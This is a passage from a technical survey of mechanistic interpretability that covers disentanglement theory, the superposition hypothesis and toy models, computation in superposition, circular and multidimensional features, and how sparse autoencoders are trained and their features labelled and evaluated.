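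The study used small, mostly artificial images and a single network design, so the percentages may not hold in other settings. It also found no consistent sign that more disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues interpret that result cautiously, since the methods had not reliably produced disentangled representations.

### What makes the factors recoverable

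The most direct remedy is to use labels. If every sentence is labeled by tense, for example, researchers can look for a direction that tracks tense. But this works only for concepts that somebody has thought to label, and much of the appeal of a learned dictionary is that it might find concepts nobody has labeled.

Watching the factors change can replace some of the labels. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that static observations are not enough to learn the kind of representation Higgins and colleagues define. Other results use pairs of observations in which some factors stay the same, or a recorded variable that affects the factors strongly enough, such as time or an agent's action.

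Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, prove that sparse influences among factors can be enough for disentanglement. In their example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball, and the learner receives only the images and the commands sent to the robot. The tree's position depends only on its own previous position. The robot's position depends on its own previous position, the tree's (they can collide) and the command. The ball's position depends on the previous positions of all three objects, which brings the total to seven links.

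Suppose a learner replaces the positions of the tree and the robot with their sum and their difference. The sum and the difference each generally depend on the previous sum, the previous difference and the command, and the ball depends on itself, the sum and the difference, so there are nine links. A learner that picks the representation with the fewest links, among those that fit the data equally well, will reject this mixture.

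The theorem requires the learned model to reproduce the distribution of the data exactly, with no more links than the true model has. The factors must also influence each other in sufficiently varied ways, which rules out coincidental cancellations. The pattern of links must also single out each factor, as it does when every factor influences its own next value and no two factors influence each other. Interventions can also single out the factors, even if nobody knows which factors they affect. For example, if there are three factors and three interventions that each affect a different pair, each factor is the only one shared by some two interventions. When all the conditions hold, the learned factors match the true ones except for their order and a separate rescaling of each.

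Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten factors, which a randomly initialised network mixed into 20 observed numbers. The method recovered the individual factors better than existing methods, most of which recovered them only as linear mixtures. Penalising links also helped on most of the data sets that broke one of the theorem's assumptions, but the improvement was smaller.

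However, a sparse autoencoder is trained for a different kind of sparsity, in which only a few features are active at a time. The tree, the robot and the ball all have a position in every frame, and only the links between them are sparse. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for sparse autoencoders.

### When the sparser code is more entangled

Rewarding sparse activations can work against disentanglement. Suppose 10% of the tokens in a collection are French, and 2% have an accented letter. Nearly all the accented tokens are French, but a few, such as "café", appear in English text. One dictionary has separate entries for "French" and "accent". Another has an entry for French tokens without an accent and an entry for French tokens with one.

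| Tokens | Share of text | Active entries, separate dictionary | Active entries, merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, no accent | 8.1% | 1 | 1 |
| French, accent | 1.9% | 2 | 1 |
| English, accent | 0.1% | 1 | 1, inaccurately |
| Average L0 | | 0.120 | 0.101 |

The merged dictionary is sparser, and its only drawback is an error on one token in a thousand. A typical objective to minimize is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. Suppose the directions for "French" and "accent" are perpendicular unit vectors, and each concept has strength one when present. On accented French tokens, the sparsity penalty is roughly $2\lambda$ for the separate dictionary and $\sqrt{2}\lambda$ for the merged one. On "café", the merged entry leaves a squared error of about one half. Over all tokens, the merged dictionary has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about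 0.045. This is a mild penalty, since it reduces the activation of an entry that is active alone by only about 2%. A third entry for accents in English would remove the error without raising the average L0.

But the merged dictionary is less disentangled. Adding an accent to a French word switches one entry off and another on, and setting the merged entry to zero removes both concepts. The entry that appears to represent "French" is also inactive on 19% of French tokens, a failure known as feature absorption.

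The two concepts do not always occur together, and Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that, in theory, a couple of exceptions are enough to make them separable. But the English tokens add only a small error to the objective, so training can leave it uncorrected.

### Tests on language models

Mueller and colleagues tested how well several methods separate concepts in language models when the concepts are correlated. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They correlated the science domain with positive sentiment by over-sampling sentences that had both, raising the correlation in steps from 0 to 1. In a second series, they correlated the past tense with the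 passive voice. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlations.

Mueller and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which have about 70 million and two billion parameters. The first two were the standard ReLU design and Top-K, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. The third, SpADE, makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are laid out in activation space. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from differences between the activations for two sentences and favours explanations in which few concepts changed. They compared these with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the labels, and with public autoencoders trained on ordinary text.

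The first tests measured how well features tracked the concepts. Probes did best until the correlation reached about 0.9, and SSAEs and Top-K autoencoders generally did best among the methods without labels. Probes and SpADE got worse once the correlation passed 0.5, while SSAEs performed steadily throughout. Most features helped predict only one concept, so they were well disentangled by the usual definition. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe usually needed about ten of them to perform near its best.

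Mueller and colleagues then changed the features. For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", they took the most strongly correlated feature and set it to five times its maximum activation. A probe on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. They defined the selectivity of the feature for value $i$ as

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the intended value and the sum covers the values of the other three concepts. Features usually moved the intended value in the right direction, but they moved many others too. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the ReLU, Top-K and SSAE dictionaries in both models. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine values, though, so the intended change is still about twice the average unintended one.

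Correlated training data does not seem to be the main cause, because raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity in some cases and raised it in others. Nor did sparsity predict selectivity well. In Pythia, with a correlation of 0.1, the ReLU autoencoder had about 55% of its features at zero and the SSAE 99%, but both had an average selectivity of 0.29. Top-K, with 98% at zero, scored 0.84. (The SSAE works on differences and on a later layer, so the comparison is rough.)

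The features did not interfere with one another, either. When Mueller and colleagues changed two at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). Each feature affected several concepts on its own.

Five times the maximum is a very strong edit and may cause side effects that a weaker one would not. The study also used artificial sentences and small models. Even so, it is good evidence that a feature can respond to one concept and still affect others when it is changed.

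*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, tested the same property on factual knowledge in a larger model, Llama 2 7B. It takes a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the proposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia", and the Cause score is the share of such replacements that succeed. The same replacement should not stop the model from completing "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Iso score is the share of other attributes that stay unchanged in this way, and the final score is the average of the two.

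Replacing the entire activation vector, without separating anything in it, scored about 40%. A sparse autoencoder scored 49% on entities it had not seen in training and 47% on new prompts. The best method, which used labelled examples to learn which replacements should change the answer and which should not, scored 60% on unseen entities and 66% on new prompts. The autoencoder was an early one with 16,384 features, so later ones may do better. The best method found subspaces of about 160 dimensions rather than single readable units, which fits the definition based on transformations better than the usual one.

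A perfect score may not be desirable. Country determines continent, so a model that places Paris in Japan ought to also place it in Asia, but the benchmark counts that as a failure. Country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude. All five methods that used labels did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself represents the attributes in each pair together.

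## Whether networks store more concepts than they have neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer of a language model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by using slightly overlapping directions for them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares such a layer to a noisy simulation of a much larger, very sparse network with one neuron for each concept.

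The hypothesis would explain why neurons are hard to interpret. If 4,096 neurons represent 100,000 concepts, and every concept affects at least one neuron, the average neuron responds to at least 24 concepts. Choosing different axes would not help, because there would still be only 4,096 of them. But if only a few concepts are active on any one input, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, which is the structure that sparse coding is designed to find. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) ranks four quantities, each far smaller than the next: active features, neurons, total features, and patterns of active features.

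Concepts whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Suppose 50 concepts are active at strength one, and all the directions are random in 4,096 dimensions. The dot product with the direction of an inactive concept should be 0, but it is typically about plus or minus 0.11. Among a million inactive concepts, the largest would be about 0.5. To avoid false positives, a later layer would have to filter out everything below about half the strength of an active concept.

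### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce superposition in a model small enough to inspect completely. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ artificial features. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

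Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

One experiment had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the model stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest, however sparse the inputs were. With the ReLU, it did the same on dense inputs. As the inputs became sparser, it began to store extra features in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, starting with the less important ones. On still sparser inputs, it used more crowded arrangements, and even the most important features shared dimensions.

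Sparsity lets a model store two features in one dimension with little error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider a one-dimensional model and two independent features that each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the model stores one feature and always reports the other as absent, its average squared error is $p$. It could instead store the difference $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reconstruct the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This reconstruction is exact unless both features are active, when they cancel and the model misses both, so the average squared error is $2p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. The ReLU is essential because a linear reconstruction from $h$ can account for at most half the variance of either feature.

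With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best models that Elhage and colleagues trained arranged the directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If the first feature is active at strength 1, the five readings before the bias and the ReLU are

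$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

The ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the true signal. A bias of −0.31 also removes the two false positive readings, but it reduces the true signal to 0.69 and deletes any signal weaker than 0.31. The model can compensate by making its directions longer, which amplifies both the signal and the interference. The following errors are averages over inputs with exactly one active feature.

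| Arrangement | Length of directions | Bias | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features stored cleanly, three dropped | 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Pentagon, interference left in | 1 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Pentagon, interference removed | 1 | −0.31 | 0.076 |
| Pentagon, interference removed, signal restored | 1.20 | −0.45 | 0.032 |
| Pentagon, near the best compromise | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.016 |

Removing the interference therefore helps only if the model also strengthens the signal, and leaving a little interference is better than removing all of it. Elhage and colleagues found this combination in their trained models, which had a slight negative bias and longer directions. Even the best pentagon arrangement of five features fails when many of them are active at once. If all five are active at the same strength, their directions cancel, and the model cannot distinguish that input from an empty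 one.

Larger models also arranged their features in regular shapes, including triangles and tetrahedra, when all the features were equally common and important. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly specific to the toy model. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that it does so in language models, because the researchers chose the features, their sparsity and a task that consists entirely of reconstructing them.

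### Superposition is not the same as polysemanticity

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, two neurons can store two features along the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere. As Shi and colleagues point out, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own coordinate again. (This example requires activations that can be negative, because two perpendicular directions cannot share a neuron if activations are never negative.) They also describe experiments in which the random starting weights put several features on one neuron, and the features stayed there after training even though the layer had room to separate them.

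The pentagon is an example of superposition without polysemantic neurons. If we treat $h$ as a two-dimensional residual stream and the five output units as neurons in the next MLP block, the stream holds five features. With the full bias of −0.31, each neuron responds to only one of them as long as the features are active one at a time. MLP blocks are usually wider than the stream, so a transformer could use this arrangement on a large scale.

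In superposition, a single layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some features must share neurons. This sharing can be easy to miss. A neuron that is positive for one feature and negative for another looks monosemantic to anyone who examines only its positive activations.

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because rotated axes or accidents of training can also produce them. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from each of the three.

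### Computing with overlapping features

A layer that stores features compactly may still need many neurons to compute anything new from them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the early toy models were mostly about representation and involved little real computation.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a network can compute, for every pair among $m$ on-or-off features, whether both are on, when only a few features are on at once. The obvious method uses a separate neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, for each pair, which requires $m(m-1)/2$ neurons. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead takes a random subset of the features as input and is active if at least two of them are on. To check a pair, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both members. If both are on, all of these neurons are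 active. Otherwise, a neuron in the group can be active only if other features in its subset are on, which is rare when inputs are sparse.

The number of neurons this requires grows only as $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$, where $m$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the error. But this is fewer than the obvious method needs only when $m$ is enormous. For a million features and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 2.5 trillion neurons (using base-2 logarithms and omitting constant factors), while the obvious method needs 500 billion. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number required rises to roughly $\sqrt{m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

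Errors also build up over many layers. Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that correct errors in the features between steps, and argue that a network of width $d$ can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ on nearly all inputs. Shi and colleagues call the argument for this multi-layer result a proof sketch.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit in the other direction. They consider an architecture whose weights must be able to implement any task in a large family, such as any reordering of $m'$ features. There are $m'!$ reorderings, so it takes about $m'\log_2 m'$ bits to specify one, and the parameters have to contain those bits. A fixed number of layers with $n$ neurons each has on the order of $n^2$ parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, then

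$$n \ge c\,\sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

for some constant $c$, so $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. The same limit holds for arbitrary lists of pairs to check, and a construction with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons comes close to it. Merely storing $m'$ features can take as few as $\log m'$ neurons, so the gap between storing and computing is exponential. With constants left out, 4,096 neurons could compute about 1.4 million features.

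The limit does not apply to a single fixed task. Hänni and colleagues' network checks about $m^2/2$ pairs with far fewer neurons than the limit would suggest, because its weights don't have to record an arbitrary choice of pairs. But much of what a language model learns is arbitrary, such as which author wrote which book, so the limit may well be relevant to real models.

These constructions show what weights can do, but training may not find such weights. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. The first network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others, which looked like computation in superposition. Later work found that this advantage depended on an unintended mixing of the inputs in the task. Trained without the mixing, a network handled half the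 inputs and ignored the rest. It shared neurons among inputs only when the training objective used the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. Each input then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a suitable linear readout can detect every pair in a sufficiently wide network with random weights. A researcher can therefore find a perfectly readable feature that the network never uses, which is a problem for premise 4. They consider the success of sparse dictionaries similarly uncertain evidence for superposition.

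### Whether a concept is a direction

Linear features can have several dimensions, although the discussion so far has treated each concept as a single direction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah separates two claims that *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated. A feature is one-dimensional if it has one direction, along which only its strength varies. A representation is mathematically linear if features combine by addition and a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction.

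Klindt and colleagues tested whether vectors can be added meaningfully in a network that processes images. The vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball was close to the vector for a picture of both. In ten further examples, adding vectors beat a baseline comparison, but adding the images pixel by pixel did not. This supports additivity for objects that appear side by side but doesn't show how many dimensions each object needs.

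In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with separate breeds of dog. To find irreducible features, they grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

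On an ideal circle, day $k$ lies at $(\cos(2\pi k/7), \sin(2\pi k/7))$. Neither coordinate is a concept by itself. For example, if Monday is day 0, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Together, the two coordinates make calendar arithmetic easy, because moving two days forward is a rotation of 103 degrees. Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use the circles for this kind of arithmetic.

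A list of features that includes circles must allow an entry to be a small subspace instead of a single direction. Engels and colleagues therefore restate the superposition hypothesis as a sparse sum of irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Olah thinks most interpretability methods could adapt to this with little change, but that a failure of mathematical linearity would send the field "back to the drawing board". A dictionary of single directions can still describe a multidimensional feature, but *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that it may have to split the feature among many entries.

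Whether the circle is one feature depends on what lies between the days. Olah suggested that if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found that times of day shifted a weekday's representation towards the neighbouring day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing an activation along the ring hardly changed the model's prediction of when a train would leave, but pushing it in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one or two hours.

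Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim also moved an early-layer activation in equal steps around the ring of days of the week. The model's later activations and output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. In about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes in behaviour, but they intervened close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also saw a smoother response.

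The weekdays therefore look more like seven separate states than a continuum, which partly supports treating them as a list with one entry per day. But such a list would still omit the order of the days, which the arithmetic depends on. The clean-up layers of Hänni and colleagues cancel small disturbances, so they would produce flat regions similar to those around each day, although other mechanisms could too.

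Other features are harder to break up. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters it has written, and it represents the count as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Families of sparse features divide the curve into segments, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to place cells, brain cells that are each active when an animal is in a particular location. From a list of these features, a reader can tell roughly where on the curve the model is. But to understand how the model adds up token lengths to find its position, and how attention heads then twist the curve, the reader also needs to know the geometry that connects the features.

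### What superposition predicts about neurons

The most direct prediction of superposition is that researchers should be able to recover more distinct features from an MLP layer's activations than the layer has neurons. This prediction would fail if one description per neuron explained the layer's activations and effects as well as any larger set of overlapping features. The descriptions would have to cover weak and negative activations, not only the strongest ones, because a shared neuron may respond only weakly to some of its features.

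In the trained network with 50 neurons, each feature was spread over several neurons and each neuron served several features. If a language model uses superposition in the same way, silencing one neuron should slightly weaken several unrelated concepts and rarely eliminate any of them. If silencing a neuron usually damaged one concept and left the others intact, neurons would not be shared among concepts as superposition predicts.

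The toy model also predicts which concepts will share neurons. In the model, less important features lost their dedicated dimensions first, and combining rare features added less error than combining common ones. Neurons for common, important concepts should therefore be the easiest to interpret. If rare and common concepts shared neurons equally often, that would be evidence against the toy model's explanation, though not against superposition itself.

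Cammarata thinks most neurons have one main job. If that holds for weak activations too, it would contradict superposition in the MLP layers. The residual stream could still contain superposition, because single-purpose neurons could read overlapping features from it, as the five neurons in the pentagon do.

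## Sparse dictionaries and the evidence that their features are readable

If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, researchers need a way to find the concepts' directions from its activations. They could try to avoid the problem by training language models with activations so sparse that concepts never have to overlap. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that Anthropic researchers tried this and found that neurons could still be polysemantic, even when only one was allowed to be active at a time.

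Bricken and colleagues use a simple example to show that training a model to predict the next token can favour polysemantic neurons, even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and every text has one of four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or 0.69. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model unchanged and trained a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to decompose its activations.

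### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector $x$ at one place in the model for every token. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons. The autoencoder's encoder then turns each vector into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

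$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder weights $W_e$ and the biases $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The second term is an L1 penalty, which here is the sum of the activations because they are never negative. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller, without becoming any sparser.

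As an example, take two-dimensional activations and three features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Let $b_d = (1, 1)$, let the rows of $W_e$ equal the directions, let every entry of $b_e$ be −0.2, and let $\lambda = 0.4$. For the activation $x = (3, 1.1)$, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Subtracting $b_d$ leaves (2, 0.1).
2. The dot products with the three directions are 2, 0.1 and −1.28.
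3. Adding −0.2 to each and applying the ReLU gives $f = (1.8, 0, 0)$.
4. The decoder returns $(1, 1) + 1.8 \times (1, 0) = (2.8, 1)$.
5. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$ and the penalty is $0.4 \times 1.8 = 0.72$, for a total of 0.77.

The code (2, 0.1, 0) would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but its penalty would be 0.84. Training therefore leads to the code with one active feature.

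Real dictionaries are much wider. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features for the 512 neurons. Some features stop responding to any input during training, so the researchers periodically reset these "dead" features to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. No value of $\lambda$ is obviously best. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, varied it and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, in which no particular number of active features seemed the natural choice.

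Bricken and colleagues consider the limits of a one-pass encoder partly an advantage, because a stronger method might find features in the activations that the language model itself could not extract. Like the encoder, the model relies on matrix multiplications and simple activation functions.

### Which features stay active

The L1 penalty makes codes sparse, but it also shrinks the activations that remain. In the example, the first feature has a true strength of 2, but the autoencoder outputs 1.8, because outputting 2 would raise the total from 0.77 to 0.81. Lamsiyah and colleagues review several alternatives. Gated autoencoders compute whether a feature is active and how strong it is in separate steps. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so some inputs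 can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, leaves activations above it unchanged and sets the others to zero.

The table shows these rules applied to three inputs, after subtracting $b_d$. The third feature is inactive for all three inputs, so the table omits it. The last three rules use no encoder bias. Each rule activates an average of one feature per input.

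| Rule | Input (2, 0.1) | Input (1.5, 1.2) | Input (0.1, 0.05) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | (1.8, 0) | (1.3, 1.0) | (0, 0) | 0.14 |
| TopK, one feature per input | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 1.45 |
| BatchTopK, average of one | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1.2) | (0, 0) | 0.02 |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1.2) | (0, 0) | 0.02 |

TopK discards a strong feature of the second input and keeps a negligible one of the third. BatchTopK avoids this, but its code for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, so researchers replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold after training. JumpReLU has thresholds from the start, but they are harder to train because a small change in a threshold usually leaves the output unchanged.

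In tests on language models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU were mixed. The budget can matter more than the choice of rule, and nobody knows the right budget for a language model. In a synthetic test with 128 known features, which Lamsiyah and colleagues also review, TopK recovered 98.4% of them with a budget of $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$.

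A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. Its input is the vector $h$ that enters an MLP block, and its training objective is to predict the block's output $m$:

$$\Big\|m - b - \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)$$

An autoencoder trained on $m$ describes the block's output but not how the block computes it. A transcoder replaces the whole block, using a wider, sparser layer of features instead of the original neurons. Each feature has an encoder row that reads from the residual stream and a direction that it adds to the stream. The dot product of one feature's direction with a later feature's encoder row therefore measures the direct connection between them. Ignoring normalisation, this value is the same for every input.

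### From a feature to a label

Training produces directions without names. The simplest way to name a feature is to read the texts on which it is most active and guess what they have in common. Dictionaries soon became too large for people to do this for every feature, so researchers gave the job to language models. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in 2023 for neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues adapted it to features:

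1. Measure the feature's activation on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and ask it to explain when the feature is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the activation on every token of five more highly activating fragments and five random ones.
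4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

This correlation is called the simulation score. For the first five features in one dictionary, it ranged from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (the number 5, with some weaker activity on names).

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that need less because the model gives only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model predicts from the label whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the label describes them. The two tests can give different scores for the same label. For example, one feature was labeled as verbs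 that link a subject to additional information, and this label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It identified the right tokens but didn't specify enough about the contexts in which they activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels described the features' activity in 700 contexts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores, 0.60 for simulation scores and 0.59 for detection scores.

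All of these tests depend heavily on the examples that should not activate the feature. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so random passages are usually unrelated to them, and a vague label can pass. Near misses, such as "The secretary near the cars" for a plural-subject feature, are much harder tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds near misses by choosing texts that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the feature itself. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) finds that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and uses similar sentences as counterexamples to revise them.

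Hard negatives are especially important for abstract labels. A feature that is active when a model reasons might only be responding to phrases that often accompany reasoning, such as "let us reason step by step". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) shows in a simplified setting that sparsity can favour features that respond to such phrases, because a stock phrase is a compact signal while reasoning takes many forms. The paper tests for this by inserting words typical of reasoning into other text and by searching for counterexamples.

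*SAEExplainer* (2026) starts from the label and generates new passages, some that fit it and some that do not. The label passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the passages that fit. This criterion is lenient, but it can expose a label that fits only the passages already collected.

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its activating texts have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. A low score on the usual tests may therefore mean that the labeller looked at the feature's inputs when it should have looked at its effect on the output.

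### The founding evidence

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, focusing on a dictionary that split its 512 MLP neurons into 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead and 292 were almost never active, which left 3,636 features, or about seven per neuron.

One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. No neuron is equivalent to this feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. Turning the feature off makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, and holding it at its highest value makes the model produce Arabic after a list of numbers.

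The researchers chose this feature because it was easy to test. To find out whether typical features are readable, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn divided each one's range of activity into 11 intervals and scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, so that weak activations counted as well as strong ones. A high score required a confident, specific hypothesis that matched both the activating texts and the effects on the output. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Jermyn considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis.

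Automated tests also found features easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic's model Claude wrote labels for both and predicted activations from them, and its predictions were significantly better for features. In another test, Claude used the label to judge whether the unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is especially informative because the autoencoder's training did not use the units' effects on the output.

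The features described only part of what the layer does. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. Jermyn's ratings are one person's judgements about one very small model, and researchers now disagree about whether neurons in larger models are as unreadable.

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They used simulation to compare 150 sparse features with 150 units from each of four alternatives: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components, and components from independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for directions with strongly non-normal activity.

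Sparse features had much higher average scores than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and was small in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in late layers may be more complex, or that a labeller given only input text may miss how these features affect the output. Scores fell when the researchers tested the labels on random fragments alone, but sparse features still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

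The residual stream's coordinates, which are not a privileged basis, scored no better than random directions. MLP neurons are the fairer comparison. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead, so a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could have fewer usable features than neurons.

The dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has more features than the layer has neurons, as superposition predicts. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the researchers chose the dictionary's size. Cunningham and colleagues found that features were about as interpretable when the dictionary had fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions, so finding readable features is not by itself evidence of superposition.

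### Newer comparisons

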